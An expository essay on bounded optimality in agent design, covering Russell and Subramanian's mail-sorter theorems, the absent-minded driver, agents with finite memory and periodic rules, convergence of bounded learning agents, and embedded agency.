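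Here k = 0 means nothing has run yet, and S(0, t) = 0. For example, S(2, 7) is the best value for finishing r₂ at 7 seconds. If r₁ runs first, it is worth 0.16 at 2 seconds, and r₂ then adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. Idling for two seconds and then running r₂ would be worth only 0.15. Appending the highest-quality procedure to a sequence never lowers its value, so the best value overall is in the last row. Tracing the choices of k backwards from that value recovers the sequence.

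If L is the total run time of all the procedures, the table has n rows and L columns, and computing each entry requires comparing at most n values of k. The time required is therefore O(n²L), which means it grows no faster than n²L (Theorem 3). For 40 procedures with run times of 1, 2, ..., 40 seconds, L is 820 and n²L is about 1.3 million.

The factor L makes the algorithm sensitive to the unit of time. If the designer records the same run times in milliseconds instead of seconds, each number gets only about ten bits longer, but the table gets a thousand times wider. Rounding the run times gives an approximate solution in polynomial time. Russell and Subramanian have no proof that the exact problem is hard in general, but they cite John Binder's result that any algorithm that can only look up individual values of P needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case. The problem is easier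 for some distributions. If the deadline is exponentially distributed, the chance of an interruption during a procedure doesn't depend on when the procedure starts, and finding the best sequence takes O(n²) time. If the deadline is uniformly distributed, finding it takes O(n²) time when the procedures can all finish before the last possible deadline, and O(n³) when they can't, as in the example.

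### The simulated sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated sorter with 40 networks, whose run times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network with run time t reads a zip code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). This gives 59% for the 1-second network, 93% for the 3-second one and 99.5% for the 6-second one. A letter in the correct bin earns 1 and a letter in the wrong bin 0. An extra procedure with no run time recommends rejection, so the machine always has an action available. The intervals between letters follow a Poisson distribution. They compared four kinds of program:

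- the best sequence, as constructed by the algorithm
- the best single network
- the network whose run time equals the mean interval, which finishes for about half of the letters
- the network that finishes for 90% of the letters

Each program's score was its utility per second, which combined accuracy, the rejection rate and the speed of sorting. The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about 6 letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher. The 90% network did badly when letters came every 3 seconds or faster, but did as well as the best single network at mean intervals above 4 seconds. The network matched to the mean interval did well only when letters came very fast. At mean intervals above 5 seconds it was far behind, because a longer run time then adds almost no accuracy, while half of the letters still arrive too soon.

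The sequence gains mostly by rejecting fewer letters. A short network gives the machine a usable answer early, and a longer one improves on it if there is time. When letters come every 1 to 4 seconds, a few short networks do better than a single longer one.

The size of the advantage depends on the scoring. If only correct sorting counts, so that a rejected letter is worth as little as a misdirected one, then by the value formula the best sequence is ahead by only 1 to 2% with Poisson intervals averaging 10 seconds. Most of the 7% therefore presumably comes from the other terms in the score, whose weights Russell and Subramanian don't give. They also say the 7% is obtainable "with no extra computational resources". This is true of processing time, but a machine that runs several networks has to store all of them, and the paper's model limits only the size of each network.

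In another test, Russell and Subramanian kept the mean interval at 20 seconds and varied the spread of the intervals. The best sequence scored about the same at every spread, and its lead over the best single network grew as the spread increased. A designer limited to one network must choose between one that is often too slow and one that is less accurate than time usually allows. They conclude that an agent with limited computing power should have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated. They assumed both the accuracy curve and the arrival times, so the result supports this conclusion only for tasks in which short procedures are already fairly good.

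### Learning the procedures

So far the designer has known every quality and run time in advance. In Theorem 7, Russell and Subramanian ask how much a designer loses by learning the procedures and their qualities from examples. Suppose that for each run time, the learning algorithm returns a procedure whose quality is within ε of the best possible one, and an estimate of this quality that is off by at most ε_q. If l is the program that the designer constructs from these estimates, then

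V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q.

The proof starts with the best program and replaces each of its procedures with the learned procedure of the same run time. The value of a program is a weighted average of qualities, so the new program s is worth at most ε less than the best one. The designer may prefer another program l to s, but only if l's estimated value is at least as high. The estimate for l may be too high by up to ε_q and the estimate for s too low by up to ε_q, so l is worth at most 2ε_q less than s. The designer therefore loses at most ε + 2ε_q, which is 0.04 per letter if ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01.

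The theorem assumes that run times and the deadline distribution are known, and that letters keep coming from the same distribution. It also assumes a language of procedures in which a learner can find one nearly as good as the best without knowing the form of the correct rule. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie showed in 1992 that this is possible for some languages, using a number of examples that grows only polynomially. Learning takes place outside the agent, which then runs a fixed program.

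Russell and Subramanian state that the bound holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in the best program, δ is the chance that a learned procedure misses its target by more than ε, and δ_q is the chance that an estimate of a procedure's quality is off by more than ε_q. This seems too high. The designer's program can contain any of the n learned procedures, and the construction favours those whose quality has been overestimated, so the estimates for all n have to be accurate. A safer figure is 1 − mδ − nδ_q. With m = 2, n = 40 and both chances at 0.001, the guaranteed probability falls from 0.996 to 0.958.

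This is easy to fix. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 38,000 test letters are enough to estimate a network's accuracy to within 0.01 with δ_q = 0.001. Raising the guarantee back to 0.996 takes about 53,000 letters. All the networks can be tested on the same letters.

### Good enough on a faster machine

Even with perfect knowledge, strict bounded optimality is a demanding standard, since a program fails it if a single instruction could be saved to useful effect. Theorists who study algorithms face the same difficulty and usually ignore constant factors. They care whether sorting n items takes on the order of n² steps or n log n, but not whether each step could be twice as fast. Russell and Subramanian define a similarly relaxed standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case form, a program l meets the standard on M if there is some factor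 k such that

V(l, kM, 𝓔) ≥ V(l′, M, 𝓔) for every program l′ on M.

In their worst-case version, we instead compare each program's lowest value across environments of a given complexity, and only above some level of complexity. Then ordinary optimality of algorithms, up to a constant factor, is a special case (Theorem 8).

On the sorting belt, the careful reader meets the average-case standard with k = 2, because it is worth 1 on 2M and no program on M is worth more than 0.9. Guess left never meets the standard, because it is worth 0.6 at any speed. The standard thus separates a good program that is too slow from one that a faster machine wouldn't improve. But the careful reader is worth 0 on M, so a designer who can't get a faster machine shouldn't rely on this standard. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that meets it "unless *k* were enormous".

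A universal program can meet the relaxed standard regardless of how utility depends on time. It goes through a series of trial deadlines, each twice as long as the one before, and runs the best program for each. For the three procedures above, the trial deadlines are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. None of the procedures finishes within 1 second, r₁ is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and r₃ is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs r₁ twice and then r₃.

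On M, the universal program finishes r₁ at 2 seconds and r₃ only at 11. With a deadline distributed uniformly between 0 and 10 seconds, its value is 0.16, compared with the best value of 0.25. On 4M, it has a recommendation of quality 0.2 from 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 from 2.75 seconds, which raises its value to 0.5525. The sequence r₁r₂ on M reaches quality 0.2 at 2 seconds and 0.5 at 7, so the universal program on 4M has a recommendation at least as good at every moment.

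A factor of 2.2 would be enough here. No program on M can reach a quality of 0.2 before 2 seconds, 0.5 before 5 seconds or 0.7 before 7 seconds. The universal program matches all of these if it finishes r₃ by 5 seconds, which requires a machine 11/5 = 2.2 times as fast. A factor of 4 is enough for every set of procedures because, for any time t, the first trial deadline at or after t is less than 2t, and all the trial deadlines up to that one add up to less than 4t. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes all of these trials before t.

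A designer who owns 4M and knows that the deadline is uniform can run r₃ alone, which finishes at 1.75 seconds and is worth 0.5775. The universal program, which is built without knowing the distribution, is worth 0.025 less. Russell and Subramanian report that the universal program sorts mail faster and more accurately than the best program at every arrival rate, but they run the universal program on 4M and the best program on M.

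The universal program also needs a stopping condition. With a random deadline, it stops when the deadline signal arrives. With a fixed time cost there is no signal, and the program would keep running as the time cost accumulates. The designer therefore has to supply an aspiration level, like those of Simon's agents, set at the quality that the best program would have reached.

### Explaining human behaviour with optimal programs

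Psychologists have used the same definitions to explain behaviour instead of designing it. In *Computational Rationality* (2014), Lewis, Howes and Singh pose "optimal program problems". A researcher specifies a machine that represents the limits of the human mind, an environment and a utility function, derives the best program, and compares its behaviour with that of people. Only the researcher has to calculate the best program, since people may have acquired theirs through practice, evolution or culture.

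One of their cases, first analysed by Howes, Lewis and Vera in 2009, concerns people doing two tasks at once. Participants had to name the pitch of a tone aloud and press a button in response to a visual pattern. They earned points for speed but lost points if they pressed the button before speaking, and the experimenters paid them according to their total. People usually respond more slowly to the second of two such tasks. Some psychologists attribute this to a bottleneck that forces the mind to choose one response at a time, while others think people adopt a cautious strategy.

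Lewis and colleagues describe two machines that differ only in how they select responses. One must finish selecting the spoken response before it starts selecting the button press, and the other can select both at once. On both machines, perceiving, choosing and moving each take a random amount of time. A program specifies how to coordinate these stages and how long to wait before pressing the button. If it waits too little, random variation will often put the responses in the wrong order, and if it waits too long, it loses points for being slow. The best program for each machine therefore gives a particular predicted gap between the two responses.

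The human data came from experiments that Schumacher and colleagues published in 1999. Across four experiments, the predicted response times for the second task had mean R² values of 89%, 84%, 77% and 85%, where 100% would be a perfect fit. The machine with the bottleneck predicted response times significantly better than the one without. But the best programs for both machines were slower on the second task, so the slowdown alone is not evidence of a bottleneck. A researcher who had guessed a strategy for each machine, instead of deriving the best one, could easily have missed this.

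The test is informative because the researchers chose the program by its payoffs, not by its fit to the participants' responses. They could still adjust the machine, for example by estimating how long each stage takes for each participant, but they used other data for this. The test is weaker than a proof like the mail sorter's, since it relies on simulating the programs that the researchers chose to consider. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the machine, the environment, the utility function or the assumption that people are close to optimal. Lewis and colleagues accept that the framework as a whole cannot be falsified and can only be more or less useful.

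### How general are the proofs?

The theorems about the mail sorter are correct but cover only a narrow class of programs. Each proof relies on features of the task that many other tasks lack.

The episodes are independent because the machine returns to its initial state after every letter, so it can't learn anything from the previous one. This is harmless if letters arrive in random order. If they arrive in bundles for the same town, a program that remembers the last zip code might do better than every sequence of networks, but the machine can't run it. Independence also doesn't justify comparing programs by value per episode if the next episode starts as soon as the agent acts. A procedure with quality 0.5 that takes 4 seconds then yields 0.125 per second, while r₃ yields only 0.1, although r₃ is better on each letter.

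The proofs also treat each procedure as a black box with a single average quality, so the program can't combine results. Suppose three networks each choose the correct one of two bins 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would be right 78.4% of the time, but the mail-sorting machine can only act on one network's recommendation. One procedure also can't build on another's work. If running r₁ first cut r₂'s time from 5 seconds to 3, r₁r₂ would be worth 0.31 with the uniform deadline, and the argument that deleting a weaker procedure never delays the later ones would fail. Russell and Subramanian list procedures that use each other's results as a problem for further work.

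The proofs are possible mainly because the program language is small. Forty networks give about a trillion useful sequences, far fewer than the 2^(2^26) programs that fit on the 8-megabyte computer. Unlike programs in general, these sequences also have a simple structure, because what a procedure adds depends only on its predecessor and its finishing time. Most of the work on a real sorter would go into training the networks, which has to happen before the algorithm can start. Horvitz notes that each set of constraints on a system's design defines a different class of bounded optimality. A proof that a program is the best in its class is more useful when the class includes the designs an engineer would otherwise consider.

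Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, reviewed bounded optimality alongside two other approaches to controlling an agent's reasoning. They say it applies widely and produces a model that can run. They object that it had been applied only to episodic environments, and that all three approaches need their information beforehand, so an agent can't use what it discovers while running. They also worry that searching a space of programs yields one that works without anyone knowing how. This is a minor problem for the mail sorter, whose best program is a short list of networks with known accuracies and run times, though each network may be hard to understand. It becomes serious once the search extends to arbitrary programs.

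Russell and Subramanian concede much of this, acknowledging that they have shown only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with a larger space of programs. They expect the best designs to be arcane, and think researchers will mostly study whether learning processes converge on them. They make three claims: that bounded optimality is desirable, that one can construct provably bounded-optimal programs, and that bounded optimality is a useful way to characterise artificial intelligence as a whole. They establish the second with the mail sorter. They say the third "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

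Russell and Subramanian's main reply is that the relaxed standard should scale better. Designers can combine components that meet it into larger systems and treat the division of time between them as a separate problem, which Zilberstein and Russell had already shown can be solved quickly for systems with a tree-like structure. Russell and Subramanian also speculate that good designs will remain stable across a fairly wide range of machines, as long as the machine is neither so small that a slight change in speed alters the best design nor so powerful that it can compute perfect decisions. The machine in the belt example is too small in this sense, since doubling its speed changes the best program from the rough reader to the careful reader. Whether realistic agents fall within the stable range is an empirical question that the theorems don't address.

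Russell and Subramanian consider learning agents one of the most interesting open cases. In Theorem 7, the learning takes place outside the agent, before it starts work. If the learning takes place inside the agent, and the program is too small to hold everything worth learning, there may be no stable best configuration for it to converge on. They suggest that such an agent would have to plan for a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

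## What a fixed program with finite memory can and cannot do

In Definition 3 the architecture is a function, so an agent that receives the same percept in the same internal state on two occasions must act the same way both times. This is true even of an agent that learns, and so seems to change its own rules. With more memory, the agent could be in different internal states on the two occasions and act differently. A coin toss or a clock can sometimes make up for missing memory.

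### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home and earns him 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and earns 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel and earns 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

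In the framework's terms, the actions are "exit" and "continue", both exits give the same percept, and I has one member, so M receives the same arguments at both exits. A deterministic program therefore either exits at the first opportunity, for a value of 0, or always continues, for a value of 1. The agent function that continues once and then exits has a value of 4, but by the memory test it needs two internal states. With the states "none passed" and "one passed", a program can continue in the first and exit in the second, so one bit of memory raises the best value a deterministic program can achieve from 1 to 4.

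Suppose the driver tosses a coin in the bar to choose between the two deterministic programs. He then averages something between 0 and 1, so the toss can't help him, just as it couldn't help a designer choose between two programs for the belt. But he can also toss a coin at each exit. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

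V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3. This beats every deterministic program because the tosses are independent, so he sometimes continues at the first exit and leaves at the second.

Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow the driver any external memory aids. If he could hang a scarf on the mirror as he passed the first exit, his percept at the second exit would be different, and he could earn 4 with only one internal state. How much an agent can remember therefore depends on the marks it can leave in its environment as well as on its internal states.

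Piccione and Rubinstein use "absentmindedness" for problems in which the decision maker can face two indistinguishable decisions in one history. They credit John Isbell with showing in 1957 that, without absentmindedness, some deterministic strategy does at least as well as any random one. In any problem that does involve it, a random strategy is strictly better for some payoffs. An agent with finitely many internal states and percepts will face indistinguishable decisions if it runs for long enough. The belt machine has 30 internal states and four percepts, so it must repeat a combination of the two within 121 steps, and whether choosing at random would then help depends on the payoffs.

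Isbell had in mind an organisation whose employees act at different times on the same simple instructions. A fleet of identical machines that can't communicate is similar.

### Putting chance into the architecture

To allow random choices, M has to return a probability distribution:

M : L_M × I × O → Δ(I × A)

Here Δ(I × A) is the set of probability distributions over pairs of a next internal state and an action. The distribution must be joint because the agent may need to remember which action it took. For example, an agent might choose left or right at random and then repeat that choice forever. If M drew the internal state and the action independently, the agent would remember the wrong direction half the time.

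Alternatively, M can remain a function and take a random number W(t) as a fourth argument:

⟨I(t+1), A(t)⟩ = M(l, I(t), O(t), W(t))

Sinha and Mahajan mention this device for randomising an agent's memory. The random numbers have to be independent from one step to the next. If W were the same at both exits, the driver would again be choosing between two deterministic programs, and his average payoff would be at most 1.

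The agent function now takes past actions as well as percepts, and returns a distribution over actions. It needs the past actions because, for the agent that repeats its first choice, the first action determines the second and the percepts carry no information about it. The value of a program becomes an average over the machine's random draws as well as over environments.

A real machine also limits which probabilities a program can use. If M supplies three fair coin tosses per step, every probability is a multiple of 1/8, so the driver can't continue with probability exactly 2/3. With 5/8 he earns 1.328, slightly less than 4/3.

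### Should the driver change his mind?

Piccione and Rubinstein call their example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. Suppose he can't randomise and plans to continue at every exit, which gives a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving would then give him an average payoff of 2, so he wants to leave.

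Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so when he is at an exit, the probability that it is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he uses this belief to choose a new probability of continuing, for this exit and any later one, the best value is 1/3. But if he continues with probability 1/3 throughout, his expected payoff is only 1.

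Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. The arithmetic supports them if the driver can change only his present choice and takes his behaviour at the other exit as given. Continuing earns an average of 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he gains nothing by departing from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves reach a similar result when they treat the driver as a collection of selves who act independently.

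*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* proposes a more drastic solution, arguing that one can and should formulate decision problems so that nobody faces two indistinguishable decisions on the same path. That restriction would exclude too much here, since an agent with finite memory will face such decisions if it runs for long enough.

The designer decides once, before the agent runs, and V(p) gives the value of each choice, so the framework doesn't need to settle the dispute. A program that recalculates at every exit is another program the designer could choose. If it continues with probability 1/3, its value is 1, and the designer should prefer the program that continues with probability 2/3.

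### The agent state

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, an "agent state" is a summary of the past that the agent keeps and updates. Sinha and Mahajan compute each new agent state from the previous one, the latest action and the observation that follows. The simplest kind is a window that holds the last few observations and actions. A recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its output back into itself at the next step, can compress a longer history into a fixed-length list of numbers.

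The traditional alternative to an agent state is to keep a probability for every possible state of the environment. This keeps all the information that matters for the decision, but it takes a lot of computation and requires a model of the environment, which a learning agent usually doesn't have. An agent state needs no model, but it may lose information the agent will need later.

When that happens, the best rule for choosing actions may change with time even though the environment's rules don't. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example with states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent starts in state 1 and sees only whether the state's number is odd or even. Action 0 is correct in states 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gap growing by one each time, and action 1 is correct in the others. A correct action gives a reward of 1 and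 moves the agent to the next state. A wrong action gives a reward of −1 and sends the agent back to state 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, so an agent that is always right earns 10 in total.

Sinha and colleagues let the agent remember nothing but its current observation, and searched through every deterministic rule that repeats after L steps:

| Rule | Total reward |
|---|---|
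| Fixed (L = 1) | 4.022 |
| L = 2 | 4.022 |
| L = 3 | 7.479 |
| L = 4 | 6.184 |
| L = 5 | 8.810 |
| L = 9 | 9.607 |
| L = 10 | 8.810 |
| Using the whole history | 10 |

The best fixed rule is to always take action 0. This is right in states 1 and 2 and wrong in state 3, so the rewards run +1, +1, −1 and repeat. With a three-step cycle, the agent can treat state 3 differently from state 1, although it perceives both as odd-numbered. It could get as far as state 7 without a mistake, but the reset after state 8 would put it out of step with its cycle and cause a second mistake. The agent does better if it is designed to make a mistake in state 6, because it then returns to state 1 exactly when its cycle restarts and makes only one mistake every six steps.

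A longer cycle can do worse, as happens when the length goes from three steps to four. The best result is guaranteed not to fall only when the new length is a multiple of the old one. No cycle reaches 10, because the gaps between the states where action 0 is correct keep growing.

### What a clock costs

Under Definition 3, a clock must be part of the internal state. Sinha and colleagues likewise point out that a rule with period L is equivalent to a fixed rule whose agent state includes the time modulo L. The agent with a three-step cycle in the example is therefore a fixed program with three internal states. Comparing it with the best fixed rule without a clock shows how much a small clock helps an agent that has no other memory.

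They nevertheless regard a clock as different in kind from extra memory, and support this with the example of a T-shaped maze. The agent learns at the start whether its goal is to the left or the right of the far junction, then walks down a corridor of 2n identical cells. If it remembers only a window of recent observations and actions, the window has to be longer than 2n to include the clue. A rule with a three-step cycle works for a corridor of any such length. The agent sets off at once if the goal is on one side, and waits a step first if it is on the other. In the corridor it moves for two steps and rests for one, so it reaches the junction at a different point in its cycle depending on the goal, and can use that point to choose which way to turn.

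Using a clock is ingenious, but much of its advantage comes from comparing it with a window. An agent that can choose what to store needs only two internal states for the maze, one for each goal, whereas the clock needs three. The result is more relevant to engineers who have already chosen a window or some other fixed kind of memory and can easily add a clock.

A clock also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn a good rule. In another example, Sinha and colleagues used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward of each action in each agent state. The best fixed rule earns 2.633, and the best rule with a two-step cycle earns 6.793. The periodic version of Q-learning found the best two-step rule with one way of exploring, but with two others it found rules that earn 1.064 and 0.532, less than the best fixed rule.

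Sinha and Mahajan prove that when an agent has a clock, so that its rule may vary freely with time, some deterministic sequence of rules does at least as well as any random one. If the driver continues with probability p₁ at the first exit and p₂ at the second, his value is p₁(4 − 3p₂). This is linear in each probability when the other is fixed, so he loses nothing by setting each to 0 or 1. The best choice is p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which earns 4. Without a clock the two probabilities must be equal, and the value becomes 4p − 3p², which peaks between 0 and 1. Randomizing then raises his value from 1 to 4/3, still far below the 4 he earns with a clock.

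### A learning agent is a fixed program

An agent can learn without changing its program, because it stores what it learns in its internal state. It may therefore respond to the same percept differently today and next week. The same agent function can include both responses, because it maps percept prefixes to actions, and next week's prefix is different from today's.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, build this into their definition. A bounded agent consists of a finite set S of agent states, a starting state s₀, a policy π and an update rule u. At each step after the first,

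s_t = u(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

and the agent then draws its action from the distribution π(s_t). The agent state includes the weights of any neural network, along with all other memory and parameters. When the agent learns, u changes the weights, while u and π themselves remain the same. Abel and colleagues say that the definition covers every agent implemented so far that has no access to random bits, including DQN, a system that learned to play video games.

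Together, π and u correspond to M running a fixed program, with some differences. The state s_t already includes the effect of the latest observation, so the agent is a Moore machine. To copy each percept to its output, it needs a state for every percept, whereas one internal state is enough under Definition 3. The policy may be random, but the update rule must be deterministic, which Abel and colleagues acknowledge makes their agents less expressive. They limit the agent's memory but not the time u takes to compute, so the definition doesn't determine whether a learner will finish its update before the next action is due.

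We can see how memory affects learning with a new belt that carries items from 100 factories in rotation, 1,000 items at a time. All the items from one factory belong in the same bin, but the designer doesn't know which, and both bins are equally likely. The agent sees the factory's name and pushes the item left or right. At the next step, a lamp shows which bin was correct.

A program with no memory gets half the items right on average. A program with one bit can, without changing its code, store the bin that was correct last time and use it again. It makes at most one mistake per batch, so it gets at least 99.9% of the items right, but it keeps making mistakes for as long as it runs. A program with 100 bits, also with fixed code, can store the correct bin for every factory. It makes at most 100 mistakes in total, all during the first rotation.

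### When has a learner converged?

We would normally say the agent with 100 bits has converged after the first rotation, because nothing it could still learn would change its behaviour. Abel and colleagues give two definitions of convergence for such agents.

One concerns behaviour. An agent's minimal size at time t is the smallest number of states an agent would need to reproduce its behaviour from then on, in every future the environment could still produce. The agent has converged when this number can no longer fall. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options and the situation never changes, an agent that has settled on fixed probabilities for its choices has a minimal size of 1.

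After the first rotation, the 100-bit agent has a smaller minimal size than the one-bit agent, even though it started with far more memory. It needs three states, one each for pushing left, pushing right and doing nothing while the lamp is on. The one-bit agent needs four as long as the factories don't all use the same bin, because while doing nothing it must also remember which bin was correct.

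Minimal size never rises and can't fall below 1, so every bounded agent converges in this sense in every environment. The one-bit agent never stops adapting, but it counts as converged from the start because its minimal size is always four. To tell whether an agent has stopped learning, we have to look at what its remaining states do, as well as whether their number has stopped falling.

The other definition concerns performance. Abel and colleagues define an agent's distortion as the largest difference in future performance between any two moments, from time t onwards, at which the agent is in the same internal state. Performance has converged when the distortion stops falling. If the distortion is zero, the agent's internal state is enough to predict how well it will do.

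On the new belt, the result depends on how we measure performance. If we use the long-run average, distortion is zero for both agents from the beginning, because a few mistakes now don't change the average over an infinite future. The 100-bit agent's performance then converges before its behaviour does. Abel and colleagues prove that either kind of convergence can come first. If earlier rewards count for more, the one-bit agent's distortion never disappears, because the agent can be in the same internal state in the middle of a batch and just before a change of factory, when it may be about to make a mistake.

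Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the correct values in fully observable environments. Convergence proofs usually assume that the learner corrects its estimates by smaller and smaller steps. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear how an agent with finitely many states could do this, and they leave open whether any bounded version of Q-learning can match the original result.

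### An agent smaller than its world

Russell and Subramanian warn that a learning agent may have no stable best configuration if its program is too small. The one-bit agent is an example. No setting of its bit stays best for long, because items belong on the left in one factory and on the right in another.

Although the agent's internal state keeps becoming obsolete, some program is still bounded-optimal, and storing the last correct bin may remain a good program forever. An agent that "rewrites itself" under Definition 3 can only be rewriting its internal state, since its program l never changes.

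Researchers in continual learning have since argued that an agent needs to keep adapting because the world is bigger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) attributes this idea, called the big world hypothesis, to Javed and Sutton. The agent may not have room for the best fixed solution, in which case it should keep updating an approximate solution to suit its recent experience, which researchers call tracking. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, add that a small agent must be designed to take in, keep and discard the right information.

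In this argument, the agent keeps learning because its memory is small, even if the world's rules never change. The new belt follows the same rotation forever. To the one-bit agent, the belt seems to change every 1,000 items, but an agent with 100 bits of memory can learn the rotation once and stop.

Continual adaptation can make up for a lack of memory only if what the agent needs to know stays the same for long enough to be worth learning. If items from the 100 factories arrived in random order, the correct bin for one item would be almost no help in predicting the correct bin for the next, and the one-bit agent would be right only about half the time.

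These results are compatible. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's minimal size eventually stops falling, but this is equally true of agents that adapt forever, and it doesn't show whether they perform better than agents that stop adapting. Russell and Subramanian's remark and the big world hypothesis are about performance, and describe a situation in which a small agent should keep adapting. The new belt shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common.

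Evidence on how common they are is harder to get. Kumar and colleagues complain that the artificial environments in which researchers test continual learning change in unnatural ways and don't properly represent a small agent in a big world. *The World Is Bigger!* objects to the usual practice of making the agent small by imposing an explicit limit on it. It proposes instead to place the agent inside the environment, so that the environment necessarily has more capacity than the agent.

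## When the environment can alter or read the program

Every definition so far assumes that the agent and its environment interact only through percepts and actions, and placing the agent inside its environment means giving up that assumption. Under this assumption, f_e does not take the program as an argument, and M does not take the environment's state as an argument. The value formula also assumes that the probability of each environment, p(E), does not depend on which program the designer installs.

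The environment and an agent program can affect each other by routes other than percepts and actions. A machine is a physical object, so people and accidents can damage, copy or rewrite it without going through its percepts. Someone who reads the program can respond to its code or to what it would do, as well as to what it does.

### Damage to the belt's controller

Suppose interference from a motor near the sorting belt flips the verdict stored in the register with probability q, just before the rough reader pushes. When the verdict is flipped, a 0 or a clear 1 goes to the wrong bin, while a smudged 1 goes to the correct one because its verdict was already wrong. The rough reader's true value is therefore 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q, or 0.9 − 0.8q. Guess left stores nothing and is still worth 0.6, so it is the better program when q is above 0.375. The equations in Definition 4 give the rough reader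 a value of 0.9 for any q, because they include no way for the environment to write to the register.

A modeller can repair this by adding a percept called "interference" and specifying that M flips the verdict when it arrives, whatever the program. A fatal blow can be modelled the same way, with a percept that puts M into an internal state where it outputs null forever. A software update that arrives through a port needs no special rule in M if the machine stores its code as data, because the universal program can copy the update into memory like any other percept. But every kind of damage needs its own percept, including many that no program could use, and the specification of M gradually becomes a description of the cabinet's physics.

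Copying is harder to handle. If the plant also runs a copy of the controller on a second belt that feeds the first, the copy is part of the first controller's environment. Changing l then also changes the environment, which the separated description does not allow.

### The case against a clean boundary

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her. An agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of its environment.

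An environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output ends. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, one robot's decision could count as a decision for both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem for AIXI. An environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class of computable environments that the first one considers.

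Demski and Garrabrant mainly question the idea of choosing the best action. To compare actions, an agent needs a function that gives the outcome of each. But an agent that knows its own code may be able to work out which action it will take, and must then reason about what would happen if it did something it provably won't do.

Their example is an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each action yields. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10 by default. If S has a proof, the agent, given enough time, finds it and takes the $5. The first half of S is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. So if S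 is provable, S is true, and the agent's logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Definition 6 avoids this error because the designer compares the programs. A program that takes the $10 is worth 10, and the proof-searching program is worth 5. Demski and Garrabrant anticipate this reply. They say a decision problem always looks dualistic from outside, because anyone who can try out different agents has already divided the universe into an agent and a hole for the agent to fill, "which is most of the work".

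For many machines, though, somebody has done that work. An engineer can replace the list of networks in a mail sorter with another. The examples in *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey, show that we can't always assume the hole exists. They also expose a limit of Definition 6, which ranks programs but doesn't explain how a program should reason about its own decision.

### An environment that runs the agent

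Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, drop the fixed machine. They restate Russell and Subramanian's value formula and modify it in stages. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines what that version actually is. An external device with unlimited computing power still computes the proposal. They then remove this device and let the environment do the computing, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

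Let π₁ be the initial agent, and let πₜ be the agent at step t, including its code, its memory and anything the environment has written there. Percepts and actions are no longer separate. The value of a history up to step t − 1 is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all πₜ,

and the best initial agent is

π* = argmax V(π₁), over all π₁ of at most l̃ bits.

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into πₜ, given its history. The utility u scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ, which add up to 1, determine how much each step counts.

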